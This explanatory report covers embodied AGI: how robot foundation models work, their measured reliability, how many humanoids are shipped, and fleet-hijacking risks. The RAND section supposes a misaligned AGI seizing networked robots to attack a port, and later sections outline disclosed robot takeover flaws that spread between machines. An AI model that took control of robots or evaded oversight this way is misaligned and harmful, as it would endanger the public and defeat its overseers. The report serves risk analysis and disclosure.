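# Embodied artificial general intelligence: what robots with general AI could do, how they could disrupt society, and how open physical AI might be governed

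## What are physical AI and embodied AGI?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine. Examples include self-driving cars and a robot that finds a cup with its cameras, picks it up and puts it in a sink. Many authors call the same thing embodied AI, and neither term has a settled definition. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, gives a fairly demanding definition, in which a system must perceive physical conditions, keep some representation of what its actions will cause, act through a physical interface, and use the outcome to correct what it does next. The survey uses "embodied AI" to include simulated agents whose bodies exist only inside a computer, and "physical AI" to include systems with no single body, such as software that adjusts a city's traffic lights as the traffic changes. Both terms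 fit a robot in a real room, and this section uses "physical AI" for both.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing label that sets recent products apart from traditional robotics, but the machines do differ. A classical industrial robot repeats the one job an engineer programmed it to do until someone rewrites the program. A software agent is an AI program that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by filling in forms and updating records, but it has no body. Perlo and colleagues place embodied AI where the two overlap. A robot run by a general model takes an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements for a scene that nobody programmed. The boundary is blurry, and *Physical AI* treats it as a continuum. Carefully engineered traditional automation still works well wherever people can specify the task and the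 conditions in advance.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

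People disagree about whether the best models of 2026 qualify as AGI. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no definition, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such announcements confuse the debate. Much of the argument concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserves its internal reasoning between moves, and 62.7% on the standard setup, which preserves only the notes the model chooses to keep. The foundation that runs the benchmark says that even a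 perfect score would not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classes Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society finds the published evidence insufficient.

None of these scores measures the handling of a physical object. A model can explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate its weight, or to notice that it has begun to slip. Embodied AGI would need both abilities. The term means AGI that controls one or more robot bodies able to do a wide range of physical tasks, and no such system exists. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, define it as embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world at human proficiency. They measure progress on a five-level scale modelled on the levels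 of autonomous driving:

- Level 1: the robot does a single task, such as grasping, reliably.
- Level 2: it splits an instruction into a sequence of skills it already has.
- Level 3: it handles many kinds of task, but is unreliable on new ones.
- Level 4: it copes with a broad range of tasks absent from its training.
- Level 5: it can meet almost any everyday human need without help.

In May 2025 Wang and Sun put the robots of the day between Levels 1 and 2.

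### How a vision-language-action model clears a table

A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on varied data, that can control a robot across many tasks. One prominent type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot, controlled by a VLA from Physical Intelligence, that could attempt an instruction such as "clear the table". It has two arms with two-fingered grippers, a wheeled base, a torso that slides up and down, and four cameras: one on each wrist, one facing forward and one facing back.

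A vision encoder first cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a token, a list of numbers that the model can process. One image typically yields a few hundred tokens. The instruction "clear the table" and the current positions of the robot's joints also become tokens. All of these tokens enter a vision-language model, a network that developers have already trained on images and text from the web. Because of this training, the system can tell a plate from a napkin without thousands of robot demonstrations of each.

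The first thing to come out is text. From the scene and the command, π0.5 generates a short subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then generates a movement from the scene and the subtask. Write o for the observation, c for the command, s for the subtask and a for the movement, and the model's output has the probability

p(a, s | o, c) = p(s | o, c) × p(a | o, s)

The last factor does not include the command c, so once the model has produced "pick up the plate", the reason for picking it up no longer affects how the arm moves.

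Developers have two ways to make a language model produce movement. One is to represent movements as tokens, as the model does with text. RT-2, for example, divides the range of each controlled quantity into 256 intervals and writes a movement as a string of whole numbers. Developers can then train the model on robot data and web text in the same way, but it produces movements slowly. A movement of 50 time steps on a robot with 18 controlled quantities would take 900 tokens, generated one at a time, although newer methods shorten the string considerably. The other way is to attach a smaller network, called an action expert, which produces the whole movement at once as continuous values. π0.5 uses tokens in its first phase of training and an action expert to control the robot.

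The action expert uses flow matching. During training, software blends a recorded movement A with random noise ε to give τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. At run time, the expert starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the predicted direction, ten in π0.5, to reach a usable movement.

The result is an action chunk, a short stretch of future motion. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from the same company, in which a chunk has fifty steps, or one second of movement on a robot that takes fifty commands a second. A low-level controller turns these targets into motor commands using a simple feedback rule. It pushes each joint harder the further it is from its target and damps the motion as it gets close. On the π0.5 robots this is the whole control system, as Black and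 colleagues added no trajectory planning or collision detection. If the model fails to steer the arm around a hand on the table, no separate software on such a robot will do so. That was a choice for a research machine, and a commercial product may well have more.

π0.7 executes 15 or 25 steps of a chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at fifty commands a second, then computes the next chunk from new images. If the plate slips, the new images show it lying on the table, and the next chunk can start from there. Computing a chunk takes time, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, which keeps the arm moving smoothly during that computation. When the plate is in the bin, the subtask changes, perhaps to "pick up the cup", and the process repeats until nothing is left to clear.

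π0.7's training data include the task of clearing a table by putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. Ai and colleagues also tested the reverse, with the dishes going into the rubbish, because a model trained on only one routine for a given scene will often repeat that routine and ignore the instruction. π0.7 did significantly better on this test than the company's earlier models. Still, a robot that appears to be following an instruction may be reproducing its training data.

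### Training, and why developers want the computer on the robot

VLAs learn largely by imitation. People operate robots by remote control (teleoperation) while the system records camera images and joint movements. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded movements as probable as possible given the images and the instruction.

Such demonstrations are expensive to collect because every hour of data requires a robot and a person. π0.5 had only about 400 hours from wheeled two-armed robots in real homes. In its first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from other kinds of robot or from web data, such as captioned pictures and questions and answers about images. Black and colleagues tested what each source contributed by leaving it out. Without the data from other robots, the model became considerably worse at chores in unfamiliar mock homes. Removing the web data had little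 effect on the chores, but made the model much less reliable at handling requests for unfamiliar kinds of object. π0.7's developers later included failed attempts in the training data, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When they run the model, they prompt it for top quality and no mistakes.

Developers also train robots on video and simulation. Video of people at work shows the order of actions and the use of tools, but it doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need. Simulation makes it easy to produce collisions and failures, because a programmer can restart a simulated spill from a saved state. But Perlo and colleagues describe persistent difficulty in getting models trained purely in simulation to act as intended in the physical world. Roboticists call this problem the reality gap, and their paper counts it among the causes of accidents.

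Developers would also like the model to run on the robot itself, which is called onboard computing. A remote server adds a round trip over the network to every chunk of movement, and *Physical AI* points out that a correct estimate that comes too late may be useless for control. A lost connection is worse, since the robot may be carrying a full pan when it happens. But a model that runs onboard has to be smaller. Wang and Sun found that the need for real-time control was keeping models such as π0.5 below 5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Some designs partly get round this limit by pairing a larger, slower model that interprets the scene with a small, fast one that generates the motion. Onboard computing also makes oversight harder, because a company can monitor requests to its own server and switch the server off, but has much less control over a copy running inside somebody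 else's machine.

### Why older robot safety relied on a fence

Industrial robots are strong and fast, and for decades the main protection was to keep people away from them. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) says the older safety standards were based on the premise that anyone who can map the path of a robotic arm can bound the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. Engineers know the task, so they know where the arm can go and can put a fence outside that space, without relying on the robot's judgement.

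Nobody can map the path of a table-clearing robot beforehand, because the path depends on where the plates are and which subtask the model generates. It also depends on the random noise from which the action expert starts, so two runs at the same table can differ. The robot also can't be fenced off, because its job requires it to work in the same room as the people it serves.

Knowing a robot's path is not enough to tell whether its movement is safe. In an opinion piece, Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, points out that a kettle tilts and pours in the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He wants protective layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. This seems right but incomplete. Limits on distance, speed or force don't require knowledge of the robot's plan,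 so part of the older approach still works. A fence around a learning robot in a factory, for example, still protects people. But boiling water could still reach a child even if the robot's arm cannot.

Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules for robots are a poor fit for highly autonomous systems that keep learning, and that these traits challenge existing methods of safety testing. A robot that keeps learning may behave differently after it has been tested. Researchers have not always treated the problem as urgent. Wang and Sun's roadmap does not list safety among the requirements for the robot's body until Level 5, which looks late, since a Level 2 robot able to carry a kettle could already scald someone.

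### Open weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model has open weights if its developer has published them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, is one example. The wider term "open physical AI" covers robot models, software, data and hardware designs that anyone may download, alter and use.

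Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Robot developers routinely use it to adapt a general model to a particular robot arm or chore. Fine-tuning can change which tasks a model refuses as well as which it is able to do.

Safeguards are the training, filters and limits meant to stop a system from doing harm. A chatbot's safeguards mostly concern words, but a robot also needs safeguards for its movements and surroundings. In a design like π0.5's, a safeguard that judges the purpose of a request has to act while the model still has the full command, because the action expert works only from an instruction such as "pick up the knife" and the camera images.

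Machines like these raise three questions. How much power to disrupt society could they gain through misuse, through faults in the models that run them, or just by becoming common? How far can a safety test be relied on once anyone can download the model that passed it and train it further? And what can regulation do about either problem when so many of its rules are written for machines whose task is fixed in advance?

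## How capable and how common are general-purpose robots today?

The harm or disruption robots could cause depends on how well they work and how many there are. In late 2026, the best robot models do practised chores well but unfamiliar ones badly. Makers ship tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but most go to entertainers, researchers and shops, and few do factory or household work.

### What the developers report

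Physical Intelligence has published some of the most detailed results in its paper on π0.7. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them, rates fall to 60–80%.

They also tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, it received three to six consecutive instructions, such as putting items away or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. But the score is based on individual instructions, and tidying a kitchen requires completing the whole sequence. A robot that follows nine instructions in ten will complete a sequence of six only about 53% of the time.

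In the most striking result, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although the company had collected no folding data on those arms. Most of its folding data came from small arms that are much lighter than the UR5e. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. This is good evidence that a skill can move from one robot body to another. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person, since the teleoperators were working by remote control through two-fingered grippers.

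Robots still can't do long, unfamiliar chores without help. Simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which takes several stages and up to five minutes, doesn't work. A person has to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on the coaches' instructions, and with this model giving the instructions, the robot did roughly as well as it had with a live coach. The wording matters a great deal. In an early air-fryer experiment, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. It is also hard to tell how new the task was. Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data on it, but similar appliances appeared in its human videos and in outside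 datasets, and Ai and colleagues concede that they can't say definitively which tasks such a large dataset leaves out.

Google DeepMind's robots have more complicated hands. Its Gemini Robotics 2 model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced in July, controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports these success rates from Google's own tests:

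| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a zip bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Insert a part precisely | 89.6% |
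| | Pack a set of different tools | 78.9% |
| | Pick and place objects in general | 74.2% |

Innovation Post gives no trial counts with these figures, so small differences may mean nothing, though the large ones are probably real. The robot removes a bulb far more reliably than it screws one in, perhaps because screwing it in means lining up a thread that a person would find by feel. The simple grippers also did better than the humanlike hands, though on different tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), Google says that the humanoid's speed needs improvement and that the company is still working towards human-level dexterity. Google's best system may already be better than the July figures suggest, because *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor on 10 November and claims that it has better dexterity, reliability and safety.

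### What happened when outsiders ran the test

Companies choose their own tasks and conditions, so their numbers are hard to compare. In April 2026, Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) noted that robotics had no widely accepted benchmark that outsiders could use to check a claim like π0.7's. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since gone some way towards providing one. It tested eight AI systems between 17 September and 28 October at homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories, mainly in Asia. Five were VLAs, including π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The other three were general AI agents steering the robots, and they did about as well as the VLAs.

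In the test's Open Track, the systems got no training for the particular task. An evaluator made up a task from whatever objects were at hand, then ran two systems on it one after the other without knowing which was which. Evaluators made 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, including stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

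That is far below the success rates of 80% to 90% that the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) gives as typical of published research on controlled benchmarks. The other part of RoboColosseum, which tested VLAs in close to ideal conditions, suggests why. Each VLA received 100 demonstrations of every task, recorded by operators on the same robot at the same site, and then had 25 attempts. π0.5 averaged 93.6% across five tasks on a pair of YAM arms and 84% on a Franka research arm. GR00T averaged 82.4% on the SO-101, a low-cost arm, but only 42.4% on the Franka.

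Even with this training, results were erratic. On the Franka arm, the model LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in a holder. Another model, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but put the marker in the holder 88% of the time. Evaluators stopped two series of trials for safety reasons, one after a single attempt. On the G1, a walking humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, no model completed any of the five tasks. The best model met 23.2% of the intermediate criteria on average.

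RoboColosseum has limits as a measure of the frontier. It included no model from Google, Figure, Tesla, Skild or Generalist, and it tested π0.5 instead of the newer π0.7. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that companies such as Skild and Generalist have shown compelling demonstrations, but consider reliability in real conditions still to be established. The comparison may also favour MolmoAct2, which outperformed the other four VLAs, because on two of the robots the VLA versions used for untrained tasks learned from MolmoAct2's datasets. Evaluators who invent tasks may also choose harder ones than customers would request. Correcting for these limits seems unlikely to raise the 13% result to 90%.

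### How small errors ruin a long chore

Most useful chores have many steps, and a robot can fail at any of them. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that failures are independent, and that one failure spoils the chore. A chore of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, which sounds good, a chore of 50 steps succeeds with probability

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36% of the time. To finish the chore 90% of the time, the robot needs

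p = 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.998

or about 99.8% per step. It can afford one failure in roughly 475 steps, not one in 50. Even then, a family that asked for this chore every day would see it fail about three times a month.

Real robots differ from this model in two ways that help them. First, their failures cluster, because some kitchens are harder than others. If a robot succeeded at 100% of steps in half of all kitchens and 96% in the other half, its average would still be 98%, but it would finish the chore about 56% of the time instead of 36%. It would always finish in the easy kitchens and would finish 13% of the time in the hard ones. Second, and more importantly, a robot can often try again. If it noticed and repaired nine failures in ten, a 98% success rate per step would become 99.8%, and its chance of finishing the chore would rise from 36% to 90%.

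The ability to recover from mistakes, such as by picking up a dropped sock, may help a household robot as much as a steadier grip would. But the robot has to notice the mistake, and some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

Small trials can't show whether a robot is this reliable. Even 25 successes in 25 attempts, the best possible result in RoboColosseum, are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that a step succeeds 99.8% of the time, a tester would need about 1,500 consecutive successes, which is a lot of testing for a robot that may encounter different objects in every room.

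Video can also make a robot's partial success look more complete than it is. When Nguyen and colleagues asked MolmoAct2 to shut a laptop, it nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only seven, so a short clip of most attempts would appear to show a robot closing a laptop.

### Paying customers, and the people behind the robots

Some general-purpose robots already do commercial work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an announcement from October, shows a wheel loader with no operator inside loading material into a dump truck. The company presents this as a real deployment, although the video plays at twice normal speed. Other partners use its models in kitchens, on a dairy farm and in packing. In June the delivery-robot company Robot.com had nearly 40 wheeled humanoids, called R-noids, working for about a dozen customers, according to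 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One R-noid loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York.

These deployments are less general than the models behind them. Physical Intelligence describes the same cycle for each application: collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to collect next. Almond, a robot maker, needed only four days of this to get its robot to smooth the edges of a small part. But the buyer gets a robot that does one job in one workplace, which is closer to the trained-task half of RoboColosseum than to the open half. Physical Intelligence says that robotic surgery or warehouse automation "requires an entire company".

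People also still help robots do their work, sometimes remotely. A company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models praised a newer version for higher throughput and "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", in a comment that Physical Intelligence published. Having people step in occasionally is a sensible way to run an imperfect robot, but it means that throughput at a customer's site measures the combined performance of the robot and the team.

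The same problem arises in the home. 1X Technologies sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. A product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq says it is roughly 60–70% autonomous, with a person in California doing the rest through a virtual-reality headset. This figure is second-hand, and it is unclear whether it refers to time or tasks. If it is roughly right, a buyer who sees NEO load a dishwasher can't be sure whether an AI or a person is controlling it.

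Two of the best-known American humanoids are at an earlier stage. Figure began alpha tests of its Figure 03 in homes in late 2025, and Tesla has described its Optimus programme as focused "primarily on learning and data collection". Being at this stage is not a sign of failure, but these facts don't measure how often the robots succeed.

### How many humanoids exist, and who buys them

No public count covers all robots that run general models. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, calls the deployment data thin and places such robots largely at the research, pilot or early-commercial stage. Market researchers do count humanoids, so those figures have to serve as a rough guide. They are inexact because a wheel loader or a pair of arms on a table can also run a general model, and some humanoids, such as those that greet visitors, may only follow a fixed script.

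Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 in 2025. Its competitor Counterpoint forecast growth of 210% to more than 50,000 in 2026, which implies about 16,000 in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). But China's industry ministry says that China alone produced more than 40,000 in those six months, and a ministry official expects over 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times (2026).

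| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | Shipments, worldwide | about 13,000 |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | Shipments, worldwide | about 16,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | January–June 2026 | Shipments, worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | January–June 2026 | Shipments, worldwide | over 22,000 |
| China's industry ministry | January–June 2026 | Production, China | over 40,000 |

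Production can exceed shipments because a factory may not yet have sold all the robots it has built, or may keep some to collect training data. But that is probably not the whole explanation. 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure alongside one from a Chinese industry body, which also gives over 40,000 for the half-year but calls them shipments. Unless that body used the word loosely, the counts must also differ in what they include. There is no agreed line between a humanoid and a pair of arms on a wheeled base, or between a small humanoid and an educational toy, and a foreign research firm may miss small makers. These explanations are guesses, but estimates of how many humanoids exist clearly differ by a factor of about two.

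The sources do agree on growth and on China's lead. Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped this year by the end of September, so its forecast of just over 50,000 for 2026 now looks low. Chinese companies accounted for 97% of shipments in the first three quarters, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Agibot led the market in the third quarter with a 28.8% share, followed by Unitree with 26.1% and UBTech with 19.8%, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Low prices probably explain some of the growth. Unitree's R1 costs $4,900, about a quarter of the price of a NEO.

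Liu cites 295,045 new industrial robots in China in 2024, or 54% of world demand. That implies about 546,000 worldwide that year, so humanoids are still a small addition to the stock of factory machines.

Few humanoids work in factories. 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026) cites Counterpoint figures for shipments in the first half of 2026: over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, about 19% to guiding visitors and helping shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Counterpoint still classes factory and warehouse work as proof of concept. Growth since the first half of the year has come mainly from service jobs. Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Galbot, another Chinese maker, has moved its pharmacy robots from a pilot into daily operation. This is a harder test because a shop has to run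 all day and its stock keeps changing.

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70% of shipments. The two firms may not disagree, because a robot that dances at a trade fair is a commercial application that Counterpoint would count as entertainment. The Straits Times is closer to Counterpoint. It reports that makers such as Unitree have sold thousands of humanoids to universities and other robot companies, but that factories have yet to use them at scale. China's economic planning body has warned of a bubble.

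### How soon could they get much better?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, is perhaps the best-known sceptic. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that developers are leaving out touch, the sense that matters most. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video of a person at work doesn't record what they feel. He predicts that within fifteen years the machines people call humanoids will mostly have wheels and various kinds of hands unlike a human's, and that investors will have lost a lot of money on today's designs.

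Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects much faster progress. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that can run a household entirely on their own. In April 2026, after π0.7, he said the work was going faster than he had expected. His company has an obvious interest in this view, since in October it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion with no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

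The main argument for expecting fast progress is that robots in use produce recordings, the recordings improve the model, and a better model sells more robots. Investors had put more than $18.7 billion into companies building such models by mid-2026, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute, which thinks the bet may well pay off as it did for language models. There is some evidence that varied data helps. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new short tasks, whereas removing a random fifth did much less damage. They also found that π0.7 kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings, as long as each was labeled for quality, which makes useful data cheaper to collect.

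The present market may be a poor place to start this cycle, however. A robot that waves to visitors in a theme park gathers little data about using its hands. Robots in kitchens and warehouses would gather that data, but buyers there want reliability first. Developers can pay for the data themselves for some years, and remote operators produce it as they work, so the present market is an obstacle to the cycle but doesn't rule it out.

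Battery life also limits mobile robots. Unitree says its G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, and a legged robot uses power even when standing still. Wheels or a spare battery would help, and a robot arm plugged into the wall doesn't need a battery.

On the evidence so far, Brooks seems right about hands but perhaps too pessimistic about what cameras can do. The light-bulb results fit his argument well, but π0.7 folds shirts with two-fingered grippers and cameras, which most people would have called dexterous a few years ago. The R-noid already matches his forecast about wheels. Levine's date looks optimistic, given that no system in RoboColosseum exceeded 13% in any category of unfamiliar task. Repeating that test in a year, with the newest models included, would provide better evidence than either man's forecast.

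Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoid shipments by 2030, and Goldman Sachs projects a market of $38 billion by 2035. These forecasts don't establish how capable the robots will be, because sales can grow quickly without much progress in skill, as they have in 2026.

### What is missing for embodied AGI

On Wang and Sun's five-level scale, π0.7 arguably reaches Level 3. Level 4 requires competence at unfamiliar tasks. RoboColosseum's Open Track roughly tests this, and today's robots fail it. To pass, a robot would need to plan a long chore from a single request, notice and fix its own mistakes, and transfer its skills to an unfamiliar body more than 80% of the time. It would probably also need touch-sensitive hands.

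A general-purpose robot would also have to keep working over time. *Physical AI* lists reliability and long-term deployment among the challenges in reaching what it calls "physical AGI". A robot that works well for an afternoon may not work well after months of wear on its joints and grippers, and trials of 25 attempts can't reveal that.

A more capable language model doesn't make up for these gaps. GPT-6 Astra, which set off the AGI debate in September, was one of the eight systems in RoboColosseum, and it did no better than 13% either.

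## Could an attacker take control of many robots at once?

Anyone who controls a robot's software can make it film a room, block a doorway or knock somebody over, even if the robot fails at most unfamiliar chores. Since 2025, security researchers have taken over several models of commercial robot, usually one or two machines at a time. The larger worry is that robots of the same model run the same software, so they usually share the same flaws.

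Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine the worst case of this worry in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND. They ask what could happen if AGI arrived in a world already full of robots.

### RAND's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Millions of networked robots are already at work, and there will be many more.
2. Many robots share software, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them.
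3. AI will be able to find and use such flaws at scale, and then to direct the robots it has captured.
4. Robots will have bodies that can do many different things, so a captured robot could do many kinds of harm.

Vermeer and colleagues conclude that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In this scenario, customers have already bought the robot bodies, the expensive part of a robot army, and taken them indoors, so the attacker only has to replace the instructions. Security specialists would call a hijacked robot an insider threat, like a disloyal employee who already has the keys.

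The paper presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast. Its worst cases also require robots that can move around freely, handle objects dexterously, and carry enough computing power to run an AGI model. It does not cover robots that a hostile country builds for its own army.

Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible effects by attacker and by severity. Slightly shortened, their table looks like this:

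| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | (none given) |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

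No row covers an AI acting on its own, although Vermeer and colleagues elsewhere name a "rogue AGI agent" alongside nation states as a possible attacker. One hijacked robot is enough to stalk somebody, but the entries on the right need large numbers of robots working together, so they depend much more on shared flaws and on an AI that can coordinate them.

In the worst-case scenario, a hostile state or a misaligned AGI uses hijacked robots, vehicles and drones to attack a major port and its fuel supplies, while other hijacked vehicles delay the emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area, and a third of the country's container trade passes through it. Repairs might take a long time if robots had already replaced many of the people who know how to do them. Vehicles and drones would carry out most of the attack. The attacker would also need explosives, which a software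 update can't supply, and therefore people or a supply chain on the ground.

### Millions of robots, but few versatile ones

There are millions of robots, but few are general-purpose. Vermeer and colleagues reached that total by adding up market figures for mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Makers ship only tens of thousands of humanoids a year. A drone can crash into a crowd and a car can block a road, but neither can open a door and pick something up. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

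The argument depends on there being large numbers of robots with versatile bodies, but at present less versatile machines far outnumber them. That could change if humanoid sales keep growing as they did in 2026 and the robots also become more skilful.

The number of robots one attacker could command at the same time matters more than how many robots there are for each official. Vermeer and colleagues also compare the number of robots with the size of the US federal and military workforce, and warn that the robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them. This comparison proves little, because cars already vastly outnumber the officials who regulate them.

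### One flaw, many machines

The premise about shared flaws has the best evidence. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a researcher found that a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. He tested this on two of his own vacuums and gained remote control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also see the live camera feed and the stored map of the home. Over 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those machines sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He only observed those machines, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed it on its own servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install.

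Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found a similar weakness in a robot lawnmower made by Hookii. Every mower in the fleet used the same credentials. The researchers could reach all the connected mowers, at least 267, through the company's server, and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

More complex robots could have the same weakness as these simple machines. If a company manages its robots through one central service, one mistake on that service can expose the whole fleet, whether the robots cut grass or carry boxes.

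### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Most of the evidence on humanoids comes from Unitree's robots, which already had a record of security problems before the G1 humanoid became a common research machine. Two researchers found an apparent backdoor in the older Go1 robot dog that let anyone spy on customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

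In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a more serious flaw, which affected two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids, including the G1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control. The researchers said that an infected robot could also look for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without further action by the attacker. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris was particularly concerned about a police force in Nottinghamshire, England, which had begun testing one of the affected dogs and, he said, ignored his warning.

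It isn't clear whether Unitree fixed this flaw completely. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. After they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. About a year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relayed a press report that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch. This account is third-hand, and there may be a patch nobody has written about, but the only evidence of a fix is Unitree's own statement.

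Unitree responded much better the following year. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes a new way to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range, found by another researcher, Olivier Laflamme. This attack could also pass from robot to robot, though Laflamme tested it on only two robots in the same room. Unitree fixed the part of the flaw in its cloud service before he published his findings in August 2026, and it paid him a reward. It released new robot software on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the update is thought to block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

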